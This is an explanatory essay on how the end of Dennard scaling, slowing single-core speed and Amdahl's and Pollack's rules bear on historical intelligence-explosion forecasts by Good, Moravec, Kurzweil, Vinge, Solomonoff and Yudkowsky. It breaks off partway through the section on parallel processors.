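# Slowing hardware growth and the intelligence explosion: Moore's law, Dennard scaling, Amdahl's law and Wirth's law

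## Moore's law and the forecasts built on it, 1965 to 2005

An intelligence explosion is growth in the capability of artificial intelligence that accelerates because AI systems improve AI systems. The idea dates from the early 1960s. For much of its history, its advocates tied it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little added cost. Forecasters can use a steady doubling to calculate, for example, the year in which a computer will match the processing power of a human brain, or the pace of progress once such computers help to design the next ones.

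Moore's law has since become much less useful for forecasting. Dennard scaling ended around 2005, when chip makers could no longer shrink transistors without raising the power consumed per square millimetre of chip. Designers turned to running many processors in parallel, but Amdahl's law limits the speedup because some steps of a task have to wait for others. Wirth's law, which is more of an adage, holds that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. Sceptics have cited all of this as reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Whether these are good reasons depends a lot on what each forecast required from hardware, and those requirements differed.

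### Transistors, chips, nodes and FLOP

A transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. A few transistors wired together can compute a simple logical function, and a modern processor contains billions. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which the manufacturer forms all the transistors and their wiring together, using light to project the pattern onto the surface. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, then cut them apart.

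A node is a named generation of chip manufacturing, such as "5 nm". The length in the name no longer matches the size of any physical part. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, a history of the law, the transistors' gates at the 5 nm node repeat every 48 nanometres and the finest wires every 36.

The usual unit for AI computation today is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Older forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, or loosely defined "operations" or "calculations". These units don't convert exactly into one another, but that matters less for long-range forecasts, because even a tenfold error amounts to little more than three doublings.

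### What Moore predicted

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so the share of working chips falls, and past some point each component becomes more expensive. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975.

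Moore based his forecast on only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*. He later called the forecast a lucky extrapolation.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, checked his forecast from ten years earlier. He found that the most complex chips had kept to annual doubling, a rise of about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, meaning better layouts that stopped wasting silicon on isolation and wiring. Cleverness had contributed the most, but Moore thought designers could get at most another factor of four from it. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years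 by the end of the decade.

This second version lasted, and Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as transistor numbers doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Carver Mead of Caltech coined the name "Moore's law" in the same period, so the law's first slowdown is about as old as its name. The 1975 paper also describes the trend as the sum of separate engineering achievements, any of which can run out by itself.

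### Five quantities under one name

Moore's law in the strict sense concerns transistors per chip. Four other quantities improved alongside the transistor count, and writers have used "Moore's law" for those too.

A manufacturer can fit more transistors on a chip without shrinking them, by making the chip bigger. The Chip Letter compares an Intel 8080 processor of the mid-1970s, at 20 square millimetres, with Apple's M1 Max, at 425. Moore's claim was also about cost per transistor, which is the part people most often leave out. If that cost stays the same, a chip with twice the transistors costs about twice as much to make, and transistor counts can keep doubling while buyers get no more transistors for their money.

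The speed of one processor, meaning how fast it runs a single stream of instructions, depends on how quickly its transistors switch as well as on how many there are. The popular doubling time of 18 months comes from combining these two factors. Moore said he never gave that figure and attributed it to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who reasoned that if complexity doubled every two years and the transistors also got faster, performance would double every 18 months.

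Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. It combines the other measures, because it rises with more, cheaper or faster transistors and with better designs. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. Moore touched on it in 1965, when he noted that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area. This observation later became a rule, known as Dennard scaling.

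For decades the five moved so closely together that few people needed to distinguish them. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* shows transistor counts doubling every two years for over half a century, and the computing capacity of personal computers doubling every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that Moore's law was unclear, since both the doubling time and the thing that doubles vary from one citation to the next. He proposed redefining it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, which is the sensible choice for forecasting AI. But Moore had never made a claim about price-performance, and the redefinition implicitly assumes that growth in price-performance will outlast growth in density.

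### Good's argument, which had no clock

I. J. Good, a British statistician, described the basic mechanism of an intelligence explosion before Moore published his law. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". An explosive development in science would follow. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

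He condensed this into a few sentences in his better-known article of 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to passages quoted on organism.earth.

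Both pieces discuss the hardware components a machine would need, but neither uses a growth curve. Good estimated that the human cortex has about ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). He expected electronics to become a million times as fast as neurons, but thought the machine would still have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. In 1962 he attributed the speedup in AI research to better computers and better programming techniques, "especially the latter".

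Good described a mechanism but could only guess at the date. Moore's article, published in the same year as Good's second article, offered a schedule. It barely hinted at the mechanism, remarking only that automated procedures might one day turn a logic diagram into a working chip without any special engineering.

### Dating the brain-equivalent computer

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did more than anyone to join the schedule to the brain. To estimate how much computing a brain does, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, some ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

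100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its special-purpose chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general computer, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as unnatural as chess. This is only loose confirmation, since few people would have objected to a tenth or a hundredth.

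The largest supercomputers of the day were already within a factor of a hundred of 10^14, and Moravec expected their successors a decade later to exceed it. He thought the more important date was when a machine that powerful would cost about $1,000. He argued that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available. The computing power that a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and apparently every 12 months by the late 1990s. From this trend, he expected $1,000 machines to reach the required power in the 2020s.

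Forecasts of when computers will match the human brain depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article by Moravec from about 1999, gives the speed of a new $1,600 laptop as just over 500 MIPS. Reaching his figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, requires a factor of about 200,000, or between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling a year they end around 2017, at one every 18 months around 2025, and at one every two years around 2034. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power matters much less. Bostrom multiplied out neurons, synapses and firing rates to get an upper bound of 10^17 operations per second, which is a thousand times Moravec's figure but adds only ten doublings. He dated the first supercomputer of brain capacity to between 2004 and 2008 on the low estimate, and to 2015 or 2024 on the high one. Forecasts of this type can tolerate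 large errors about the brain as long as exponential growth continues, but if it fails, further doublings can't be relied on to close a thousandfold gap.

Moravec's own record shows the same thing. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed how his expectations had changed over thirty years.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected arrival |
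|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between the 1980s and the 1990s, the target rose tenfold and the budget fell to a tenth, but the forecast date hardly moved because computing costs had started to fall faster. A slowdown in that fall would just as easily push the date later.

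Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, proposed a law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage builds on the order that earlier stages produced. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reports that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time of writing. This trend began before chips, with mechanical calculators, relays and vacuum tubes. Under his theory, the acceleration can therefore continue after Moore's law ends, provided that a new technology takes over each time an old one gives out. Kurzweil (2001) concluded that the twenty-first century would see 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

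Kurzweil's figures for computing appear in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He put the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023 and one cent to buy it around 2037. In 2004 the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way quoted his dates for the capacity of all human brains combined, which $1,000 would buy in 2049 and one cent in 2059. Price-performance improves 100,000-fold between each of these four dates and the next, over intervals of 14, 12 and 10 years. That requires a doubling roughly every ten months at first and every seven months by the end, much faster than Moore's two-year doubling. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates for AI itself as 2029 for a machine that can do anything a human can, and 2045 for the singularity,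 the name he and others use for the point at which progress accelerates out of control.

That name came from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He, too, based his forecast largely on the steady trend in computer hardware.

All of these writers knew that engineers kept predicting the end of the trend. Moravec replied that engineers had been wrong before, and he thought the worries of 1996 resembled those of the mid-1970s. At that time, the smallest features on a chip were about three micrometres across, and experienced people had published reasons why they could not get much smaller, citing the wavelength of light, stray impurities and heat. Chip makers then solved all of these problems, often with methods that had existed in laboratories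 for years before anyone had a financial reason to use them.

This point is fair for transistor counts, which kept doubling, but weaker for the other trends that people call Moore's law. One of the remedies on Moravec's list was to lower the voltage, which stopped working when Dennard scaling ended. Bostrom was more careful. He expected the existing kind of silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007, thought successors would probably emerge, and believed the law had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

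### The speed explosion

In the forecasts so far, chips improve at their own pace until computers are powerful enough. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published a different argument in 1985, in which the computers themselves change that pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager writing on the internet, gave the argument its simplest form in 1996.

Yudkowsky's version, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes, starts from the premise that computing speed doubles every two years. Researchers produce those doublings, so it is more accurate to say that speed doubles for every two years of research. Now suppose that the researchers are AIs running on the chips they improve. They need two years, as humans would, for the first doubling. After that they think twice as fast and get through two years of research in one calendar year. The next doubling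 takes six months, the one after that three. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

In Yudkowsky's argument, infinitely many doublings of computing speed fit into four years. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), an early blog post on his essay, reports that he calculated a date of 2021 for the singularity from the computing speeds of the time, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, pointed out that an AI that runs a thousand times faster need not be any more intelligent. But if each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years. He added that actual infinities are physically impossible, though he saw no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

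Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked with numbers of researchers where Yudkowsky worked with their speed. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Two equations describe the system:

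dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation makes the community grow with the money spent times what the money buys. According to the second, price-performance improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff took the cost of computing to halve every four years under human effort alone, a slower pace than most later writers assumed, and this fixes *A* at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Combining the two equations gives

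dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its square reaches infinity at a definite time, whereas one growing exponentially, at a rate proportional to itself, is finite at every date. Solomonoff calculated the time to infinity for three levels of spending. If a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices (*R* = 1), infinity comes after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it comes after 11.1 years, and with a hundredth after 21.5 years.

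To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If costs halved every four years, the same machines would cost 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point about 11 years later, around 2036. Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would occur. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he trusted the equation for falling costs least. That trend had continued only because radically new technologies kept arriving, and for those nobody had yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His more modest forecast was that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

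Both versions share two assumptions. One is that chip research consists only of thinking. In Yudkowsky's series the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and in that time the AIs would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it, and move themselves onto it. If each two-year cycle instead contained 18 months of thinking and six months of building and testing that faster thought couldn't shorten, the doublings would take 24 months, 15, 10.5, a little over 8, and so on down towards six months. Progress would approach four times its original speed, but growth would still be exponential and would not become infinite in a finite time.

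The other assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each one takes *r* times as much as the one before, and the number of AI researchers stays fixed, the doublings last 2 years, then 2(*r*/2), then 2(*r*/2)², and they add up to 4/(2 − *r*) years as long as *r* is below 2. With *r* = 1 this is Yudkowsky's four years, and with *r* = 1.5 it is eight. At *r* = 2 the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and chips keep doubling every two years. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. An explosion is therefore possible even if each doubling takes somewhat more research than the one before. Economists later gathered evidence on the size of *r* by measuring the research effort behind each doubling of chip density.

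Leitl (1996) objected in a November mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky that computer power was not doubling every two years. He wrote that the field was already in "the saturation zone", memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and bloated programs were using up the gains. He recalled that his home computer of two generations earlier had started up in about a second. Yudkowsky (1998) himself gave up the series as a forecast. Replying to the economist Robin Hanson, he called it an illustration of positive feedback which "does not describe a plausible situation", since nothing justified assuming that equal doublings would continue endlessly or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it too pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence as opposed to speed.

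### Three ways to depend on hardware

These forecasts are exposed to a slowdown in chips to very different degrees, because they use hardware for different purposes.

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge used Moore's law mainly to estimate when enough computing power would exist at an affordable price. A slowdown delays that date only if it happens beforehand. In the iBook-era arithmetic above, a two-year doubling time puts the date about 17 years later than a one-year doubling time does. The weakest part of the argument is the step from enough hardware to actual intelligence. Moravec defended this step with cases from his own field, such as programs for reading printed text, which began to learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. Kurzweil conceded in Edge's *The Singularity* that the software was the more controversial half of his claim, and Chalmers thought it was the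 biggest bottleneck.

In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge considered a gloomier possibility, that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that exponential growth in hardware yields only linear growth in what it can do. Chess seems to fit. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, published a chart showing computer chess ratings rising in a straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. But whether that progress counts as slow depends on the scale used to measure it. A fixed gap in chess ratings always represents the same odds of winning, so when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against any given opponent grow exponentially.

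Solomonoff's equations and Yudkowsky's series depend on hardware for the feedback loop itself, in which AIs improve chips and the better chips make AIs faster or more numerous. A slowdown is much more damaging to them. If chips stop improving despite further work, the loop stops, however capable the AIs already are. If chips improve only after years of factory construction, the loop can go no faster than factories are built.

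A forecast can also assume no progress in chips. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed and AI systems find better algorithms to run on it, including better algorithms for AI research. Good's argument is compatible with this because it doesn't require the improved machine to have improved hardware, and Chalmers called the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion logically independent. In 1998 Yudkowsky already believed that, with a Manhattan Project and a substantial fraction of the internet's existing computers, he could build an AI of more than human ability in about ten years, with no technical improvement in any field but his own. He offered little support for this remarkably confident claim. But arguments about the future of Moore's law can't rebut a claim of this form. A sceptic has to show that the existing chips are too few, or that researchers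 can't find better algorithms without ever more computing power to test them on.

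## The end of Dennard scaling, 2004 to 2007

Growth in the speed of a single processor was the first of the five trends known as Moore's law to fail. For almost two decades, that speed had risen by about 50% a year, so old programs ran much faster on each new computer without changes. In the early 2000s, chips became too hot for this to continue. Manufacturers could still double the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but they could no longer run all of them faster on the same power.

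### Dennard's rule

A voltage on a transistor's gate, its control terminal, lets current flow between two other terminals, the source and the drain. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon below, so the gate stores electric charge. Its capacitance is the amount of charge it stores per volt. To switch the transistor on and off again, a circuit has to charge the gate and then discharge it.

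The lecture slides of Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, work out what this costs. Charging a capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* stores an energy of *CV*²/2 and turns the same amount into heat. Discharging it turns the stored half into heat as well. One full cycle therefore costs *CV*², and a transistor that goes through *f* cycles per second consumes

power = C × V² × f.

Only a fraction of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle. If that fraction stays the same from one generation to the next, it doesn't affect the comparison.

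Robert Dennard's group at IBM asked what happens to this power when transistors shrink. Dennard (1981) recalled that the group formed in 1970 to take advantage of expected advances in lithography, the projection of circuit patterns onto silicon. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) proposed dividing every length, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by the same factor, and multiplying the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by that factor. Because voltage and thickness fall together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the smaller transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the larger one. The group tested this on transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. After they rescaled voltage and current by the same factor of five, the measurements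 from the two transistors nearly coincided.

A typical generation cuts lengths to 0.7 of their previous value. Each transistor then occupies 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its former area, so twice as many fit. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls to 0.7. The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, which allows a clock 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. With the voltage at 0.7 as well, the power per transistor becomes

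0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

If twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each uses half the power, the power per unit of area stays the same. Dennard and colleagues concluded that the cooling problem would be "essentially unchanged" however many more circuits a chip held.

If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, the power per transistor is instead

0.7 × 1² × 1.4 ≈ 1.

Each transistor now uses as much power as before in half the space, so the power per unit of area doubles.

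| Change over one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2× | 2× |
| Clock frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switching cycle | 0.34× | 0.7× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× |
| Power per unit of area | 1× | 2× |

After four such generations, a chip of the same size would produce 16 times the heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes the problem for a fixed supply of power. Half a chip in the new generation uses as much power as a whole chip in the old one, so a designer who can't supply more power gets the old circuit running 1.4 times as fast. Under Dennard's rule, the same power would have run twice as much circuitry at that speed, a gain of almost three times. Keeping the clock speed the same helps, but power per unit of area still rises by a factor of 1.4 each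 generation.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through. The threshold reflects the height of an energy barrier between source and drain, and because heat gives electrons a spread of energies, a few always cross the barrier. That number rises exponentially as the barrier gets lower. The National Research Council estimates that leakage current grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. Designers could ignore leakage when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but lowering the threshold to 200 millivolts multiplies it by about a million.

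Smaller transistors do not help here, because the spread of energies depends on temperature, not size. Expressed as a voltage, it is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 1974 that behaviour below the threshold does not scale, and they worried mainly about memory chips, which need low leakage to hold their contents. They considered lowering the temperature in step with the voltage, but that would have changed how easily electrons move and disrupted the rest of the scaling rule. Refrigerating a computer also tends to cost more than it saves.

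Designers also couldn't keep cutting the supply voltage while leaving the threshold voltage unchanged. A transistor's speed depends roughly on the gap between the two, so a chip becomes very slow as its supply voltage approaches the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces leakage, but recovering the lost speed then requires a higher supply voltage, which increases switching power. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) and found that, for a given speed, power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. They inferred that the heavy leakage of the newest chips was intentional, because reducing it further would have increased switching power by more than it saved.

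Leakage first added noticeably to total chip power at the 90-nanometre node, and the supply voltage hardly fell after that. According to industry figures in Kogge's slides, high-performance processors ran at 1.8 volts in 2000 and 1.1 volts in 2005, and were projected to run at 0.7 volts in 2022. If the voltage had followed Dennard's rule from 2005, with a new generation every two years, it would have reached about 0.05 volts by 2022. That is only about twice the 26-millivolt thermal spread, which is far too little to distinguish "on" from "off" reliably in a transistor of this kind.

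Dennard's rule also requires the gate insulator to get thinner in every generation, and by the mid-2000s it was only a few atoms thick (Kogge gives about four atomic layers). Electrons can pass through such a thin layer by quantum tunnelling, which adds another leakage current. Manufacturers solved this part of the problem in 2007 by redesigning the gate around materials such as hafnium oxide, which allowed transistors to keep shrinking, according to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a 2026 blog post from The Shape of Code. But a better insulator doesn't change the thermal spread of the electrons, so the threshold voltage stayed where it was.

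### Rising heat before 2004

Processors were already very hot when leakage stopped the voltage from falling. Under Dennard's rule, power per unit of area should have stayed constant, but Horowitz and colleagues found that it had risen about 30-fold in microprocessors since the mid-1980s, mainly because of decisions designers had made to increase performance.

The main decision was to double the clock frequency each generation, although transistors became only about 1.4 times as fast. Designers did this largely through pipelining, which splits the work of each instruction into short steps and runs them like an assembly line. Shorter steps allow a faster clock. Intel's 386 of 1985 had two such stages, and Prescott, a 2004 version of the Pentium 4, had more than 30. These designs were faster but less energy-efficient. The National Research Council cites an analysis of Intel's data in which the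 Pentium 4, after correcting for improved manufacturing technology, was about six times as fast as the earlier 486 but consumed 23 times as much power.

The voltage had not followed the rule very closely either. Until the mid-1990s it stayed at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing equipment. This was practical because the industry had moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses almost no power except when it switches. Sources disagree about how quickly the voltage fell after that. Horowitz and colleagues say it fell roughly in proportion to the size of the transistors. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues found in *CPU DB* (2012), a database of 790 processors, that it fell only with the square root of that size, because a higher voltage gave faster and more reliable circuits. Horowitz co-wrote both papers, and the later one rests on a fitted curve, so it is probably the better guide.

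The database also lets us separate the effects of voltage and clock speed. Between the 386 and the Pentium 4, lengths shrank by a factor of 16, the voltage fell by a factor of only 4, and the clock became 200 times as fast. If the clock had become only 16 times as fast, as it should under the rule, the high voltage alone would have raised power per unit of area 16-fold. The extra clock speed multiplies this by 12.5, for a total of 200-fold. The actual increase was about 32-fold, because designers also found ways to save power, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. The voltage therefore mattered at least as much as the clock. Chip makers chose both to gain speed, and physics did not require either at the time.

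Commercial processors never followed Dennard scaling in the strict sense for long. Each generation of scaling made chips more efficient, but designers more than used up the gain, so power consumption rose. By the early 2000s the fastest chips drew close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling. This left no room for more power when the voltage levelled off.

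### Intel cancels Tejas

In May 2004 Intel cancelled two processors it was developing, a successor to the Pentium 4 code-named Tejas and a related server chip called Jayhawk. It would instead put two processors on one chip. John Markoff wrote in The New York Times that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" (quoted in MacDailyNews, *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors*, 2004). Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said that "classical scaling is dead" (quoted in The Kurzweil Library, *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, 2004).

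Intel's spokespeople gave a different reason for the cancellation. One told Reuters that Intel was "reprioritizing our resources", according to Semiconductor Digest. Another told IT World Canada that engineering and manufacturing difficulties were not a factor, although according to reports at the time both chips consumed even more power than Prescott. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to trouble with making high-frequency chips at 90 nanometres and with their power consumption. These accounts can be reconciled, since Intel may well have been able to manufacture Tejas and still have judged that a hotter single-core processor was a poor use of its engineers.

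Intel also cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 that it had already promoted, a chip whose clock would have ticked four billion times per second. It planned to replace it with a 3.8-gigahertz version with more on-chip memory, according to a news story reposted by Vegas Creative Software. Intel had sold processors on their clock speed for years, but it gave up an advertised increase of about 5%.

IBM's POWER6 ran at 4.7 gigahertz, which the National Research Council thought might be an exception. In its 2009 roadmap, the industry expected clock frequencies to at most double per decade. If they had kept rising 1.4-fold every two years from 3.8 gigahertz in 2005, they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2025.

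The date of the break depends on which quantity is measured. Voltage began to level off at the 130-nanometre node, before Tejas. Danowitz and colleagues describe clock frequencies as stagnant since 2000, Kogge dates the change to 2004, and The Shape of Code dates it to 2007. The difference of a few years matters little to a forecaster, because all these dates fall well before the years in which Moravec and Kurzweil expected cheap brain-equivalent computers.

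### Slower gains in speed and efficiency

In their standard textbook, John Hennessy and David Patterson track single-processor speed on a common set of test programs. Speed grew by about 25% a year until the mid-1980s, mostly through better manufacturing, and then by about 52% a year until 2003, as better processor designs added to the manufacturing gains. At 52% a year, speed doubles every 20 months and rises 66-fold in a decade.

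It is less clear how far the rate fell afterwards, though the estimates cited here are all far below 52%. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted 19% a year but later put the actual figure closer to 5%. Speed doubles in four years at the first rate and in about fourteen at the second. A graph from AMD suggested that single-processor performance had recently fallen. Danowitz and colleagues found that it was still rising with each new design up to 2011, but warned that better compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, had inflated some of the scores. On one test program, the score rose 18-fold with no change in the hardware.

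More transistors could not make up the difference. Designers can use them for larger on-chip memories, or for circuits that find instructions to run at the same time, but the returns diminish quickly. In the processor database, after correction for manufacturing technology, performance grows with the number of transistors to the power 0.37. Doubling the number of transistors therefore makes a processor only about 29% faster.

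Improvements in energy efficiency also slowed, though less severely. In 2010, Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, a trend others named Koomey's law. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. At the slower rate, efficiency improves about 14-fold in a decade instead of 83-fold.

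These figures fit the physics fairly well. Under Dennard's rule, the energy of a switching cycle falls to about a third in each generation, so efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.9 years if a generation lasts two to three years. With the voltage fixed, the energy falls only to 0.7 of its previous value, and efficiency takes almost four years to double at two years per generation. The observed doubling time of 2.6 years is shorter than that because the voltage still fell slightly and designers now had a strong reason to stop wasting power. AMD reported that it had made its mobile processors almost 32 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. A particular product could therefore still improve at the old pace, but this took deliberate design work that smaller transistors had once made unnecessary.

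### Which forecasts this affects

Transistor counts kept growing after Dennard scaling ended, and Intel's move to two processors per chip depended on that growth. Bostrom's guess that the existing silicon technology would reach its limit in about 2007 was therefore close for clock speed but wrong for density. Programs that execute one instruction after another no longer sped up automatically, a change that the programmer Herb Sutter announced to other programmers in "The Free Lunch Is Over". The popular 18-month version of Moore's law lost half of its justification at the same time, because it assumed faster transistors as well as more of them.

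Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts are fairly safe from this particular failure. Both men counted the total operations per second that a sum of money buys, and that total is the same whether one fast processor performs them or a thousand slow ones do. Moravec started his estimate from the retina, whose work divides naturally among many processors, and Good had expected an "ultraparallel" machine from the beginning.

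Their forecasts are more vulnerable to the slowdown in energy efficiency, because electricity and cooling cost money. The National Research Council wrote in 2011 that power already limited the performance per dollar of many computers. Kurzweil expected the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow 100,000-fold between 2023 and 2037. If efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, it improves only about 42-fold over that period, and $1,000 worth of hardware in 2037 would draw about 2,400 times as much power as in 2023. If efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, as it used to, the hardware would still draw about 200 times as much. Such hardware would cost far more to run than to buy, so chip prices would no longer be a good measure of the price of computing.

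Yudkowsky's four-year series is the forecast that depends most directly on Dennard scaling, because it requires each generation of chips to make the AI researchers think twice as fast. A chip with twice the transistors and the same clock speed can run twice as many researchers, but it makes each of them faster only if the program behind a single mind can divide its work among more processors. If the program can't do this, two researchers would have to accomplish as much as one thinking twice as fast for the series to still add up to four years. That is doubtful for any work in which one step has to wait for the result of another.

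## Parallel processors and Amdahl's law after 2005

After Intel's change of course in 2004, chip makers used most of their extra transistors to add processors, or cores, to each chip. Ten cores can do ten times as much work as one, but only if the work divides into ten parts that don't have to wait for each other. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, had argued that most work doesn't divide that well. This proved largely true of ordinary software, but it is much less true of neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, although parts of their training have to happen in sequence.

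### Pollack's rule

Heat stopped clock rates from rising, but designers could still have used the new transistors to build one larger, more elaborate core at the same clock rate. Fred Pollack, an Intel engineer, had already shown in a 1999 talk that this would add little speed. He compared successive Intel designs built with the same manufacturing technology, so that any difference came from the design alone. The 486 took up 3.1 times the area of the 386, and the Pentium 3.2 times the area of the 486. In general, a new design needed two to three times the area of its predecessor and ran ordinary programs only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Pollack concluded that Intel was "on the Wrong Side of a Square Law", because area grew roughly as the square of the speedup.

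Pollack's rule generalises this pattern. Under the rule, a single core's performance grows roughly with the square root of the number of transistors used in it. Doubling the transistors therefore makes the core about 41% faster, compared with 29% in Danowitz and colleagues' data.

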